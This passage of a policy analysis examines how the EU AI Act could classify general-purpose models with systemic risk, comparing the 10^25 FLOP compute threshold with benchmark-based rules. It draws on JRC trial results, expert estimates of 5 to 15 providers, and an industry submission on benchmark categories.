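The next table shows how these standards of proof apply to the JRC trial if benchmarks are the only evidence. GPT-4o is the reference model, and every weight is between 15% and 35%.

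| Result under the permitted weights | Models (of 32) | If training passed 10^25 FLOP | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches GPT-4o | 6 | Stays in the class | The Commission can designate it |
| Depends on the weights | 3 | Stays in the class | Stays out |
| Always falls short | 23 | The provider can rebut the presumption | Stays out |

With the same scores, the three models in the middle row would stay in the class if they were above the computation threshold and stay out of it if they were below. This lets the Commission decide close cases without claiming that one set of weights is correct, though it may look inconsistent. The computation threshold, which benchmarks were supposed to supplement, would then determine the outcome where benchmarks are least conclusive.

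### Predictability and accuracy

Bertuzzi described the outdated computation threshold as an early test of whether the Act can adapt to the market and remain predictable. Benchmarks would make it harder to do both. If the Commission publishes fixed weights and a fixed line, providers can calculate their status in advance, but they can also aim for a score just below the line, as banks can under the Basel method. The weights will also fit new models less well each year.

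Refitting the index as results came in would probably make it more accurate, but the Commission could then change a model's status when the model had not changed. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, changes status when the four models with weak HumanEval results are removed from the JRC table. Its developer, Alibaba, could fairly complain if its duties depended on whether an old Llama model stayed in the table.

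The Commission could reduce the problem by refitting the index only on fixed dates and judging each model by the version in force when its provider notified. This fits the guidelines' focus on the time of notification, but it doesn't settle what happens to older models as the frontier advances. Article 52 expressly lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model, so a provider whose model entered the class through the computation threshold has no equivalent right.

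### How many providers the class should contain

The 10^25 FLOP threshold covered very few models when the legislators chose it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that Inflection-2 was the one model available in the EU in July 2024 that had officially crossed it. Estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and according to the paper there might have been a handful more.

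In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations. They based this on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to act, suggesting measures such as a higher threshold, a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and thresholds based on capability.

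The figure of 5 to 15 providers is useful as a check. If a rule caught 60, it would be hard to argue that all of them had the most advanced models. The figure works less well as a target because the Act sets no quota. If 20 companies matched the leader, the definition would cover all 20. If the Commission moved the line to keep the number constant, each provider's status would also depend on how many rivals had caught up.

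A target number cannot determine the rule either. The next table shows how many developers in the JRC trial have at least one model that passes, again with GPT-4o as the reference.

| Rule | Developers (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Match on all four benchmarks | 2 |
| Match on at least three | 4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 |
| Match on at least two | 6, including Amazon but not Mistral |
| Geometric mean | 6, including Mistral but not Amazon |
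| Match on at least one | 8 |

Four of the six rules include between 5 and 15 companies. Two of them include the same number of companies, but not the same ones. With o1-preview as the reference, only OpenAI would qualify under either mean.

### What industry has asked for

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, says that relying fully on benchmarks would not give legal certainty, because models saturate them, developers replace them often, and no standard approach exists. Yet it calls capability evaluations the best measure in principle and proposes a capability-based test as an optional alternative to computation. In the meantime, it recommends a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

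These positions are compatible, but much depends on what "optional" means. If providers could choose between the tests, each would choose the one that excluded its model, and only models caught by both would remain in the class. The Commission could avoid this by fixing the list of benchmarks and using them only as evidence against the presumption.

The submission also proposes a counting rule. It concerns a draft of the Code under which a modified model could avoid some duties if it scored no higher than the original on all general capability benchmarks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* would require this only for a majority of categories. It suggests six:

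- general reasoning
- science and mathematics
- spatial understanding
- reasoning over long texts
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- software engineering

The industry's objection that the draft is too strict has some merit. If a modified model is exactly as good as the original and the categories are independent, it has a 1.6% chance of scoring no higher in any of the six, as the draft requires, and a 34% chance of scoring no higher in at least four, as the majority rule requires. But under the majority rule, a developer could greatly improve a model's autonomy and software engineering, two of the abilities most relevant to cyberattacks, and still qualify for the lighter duties. The final Code kept the stricter requirement.
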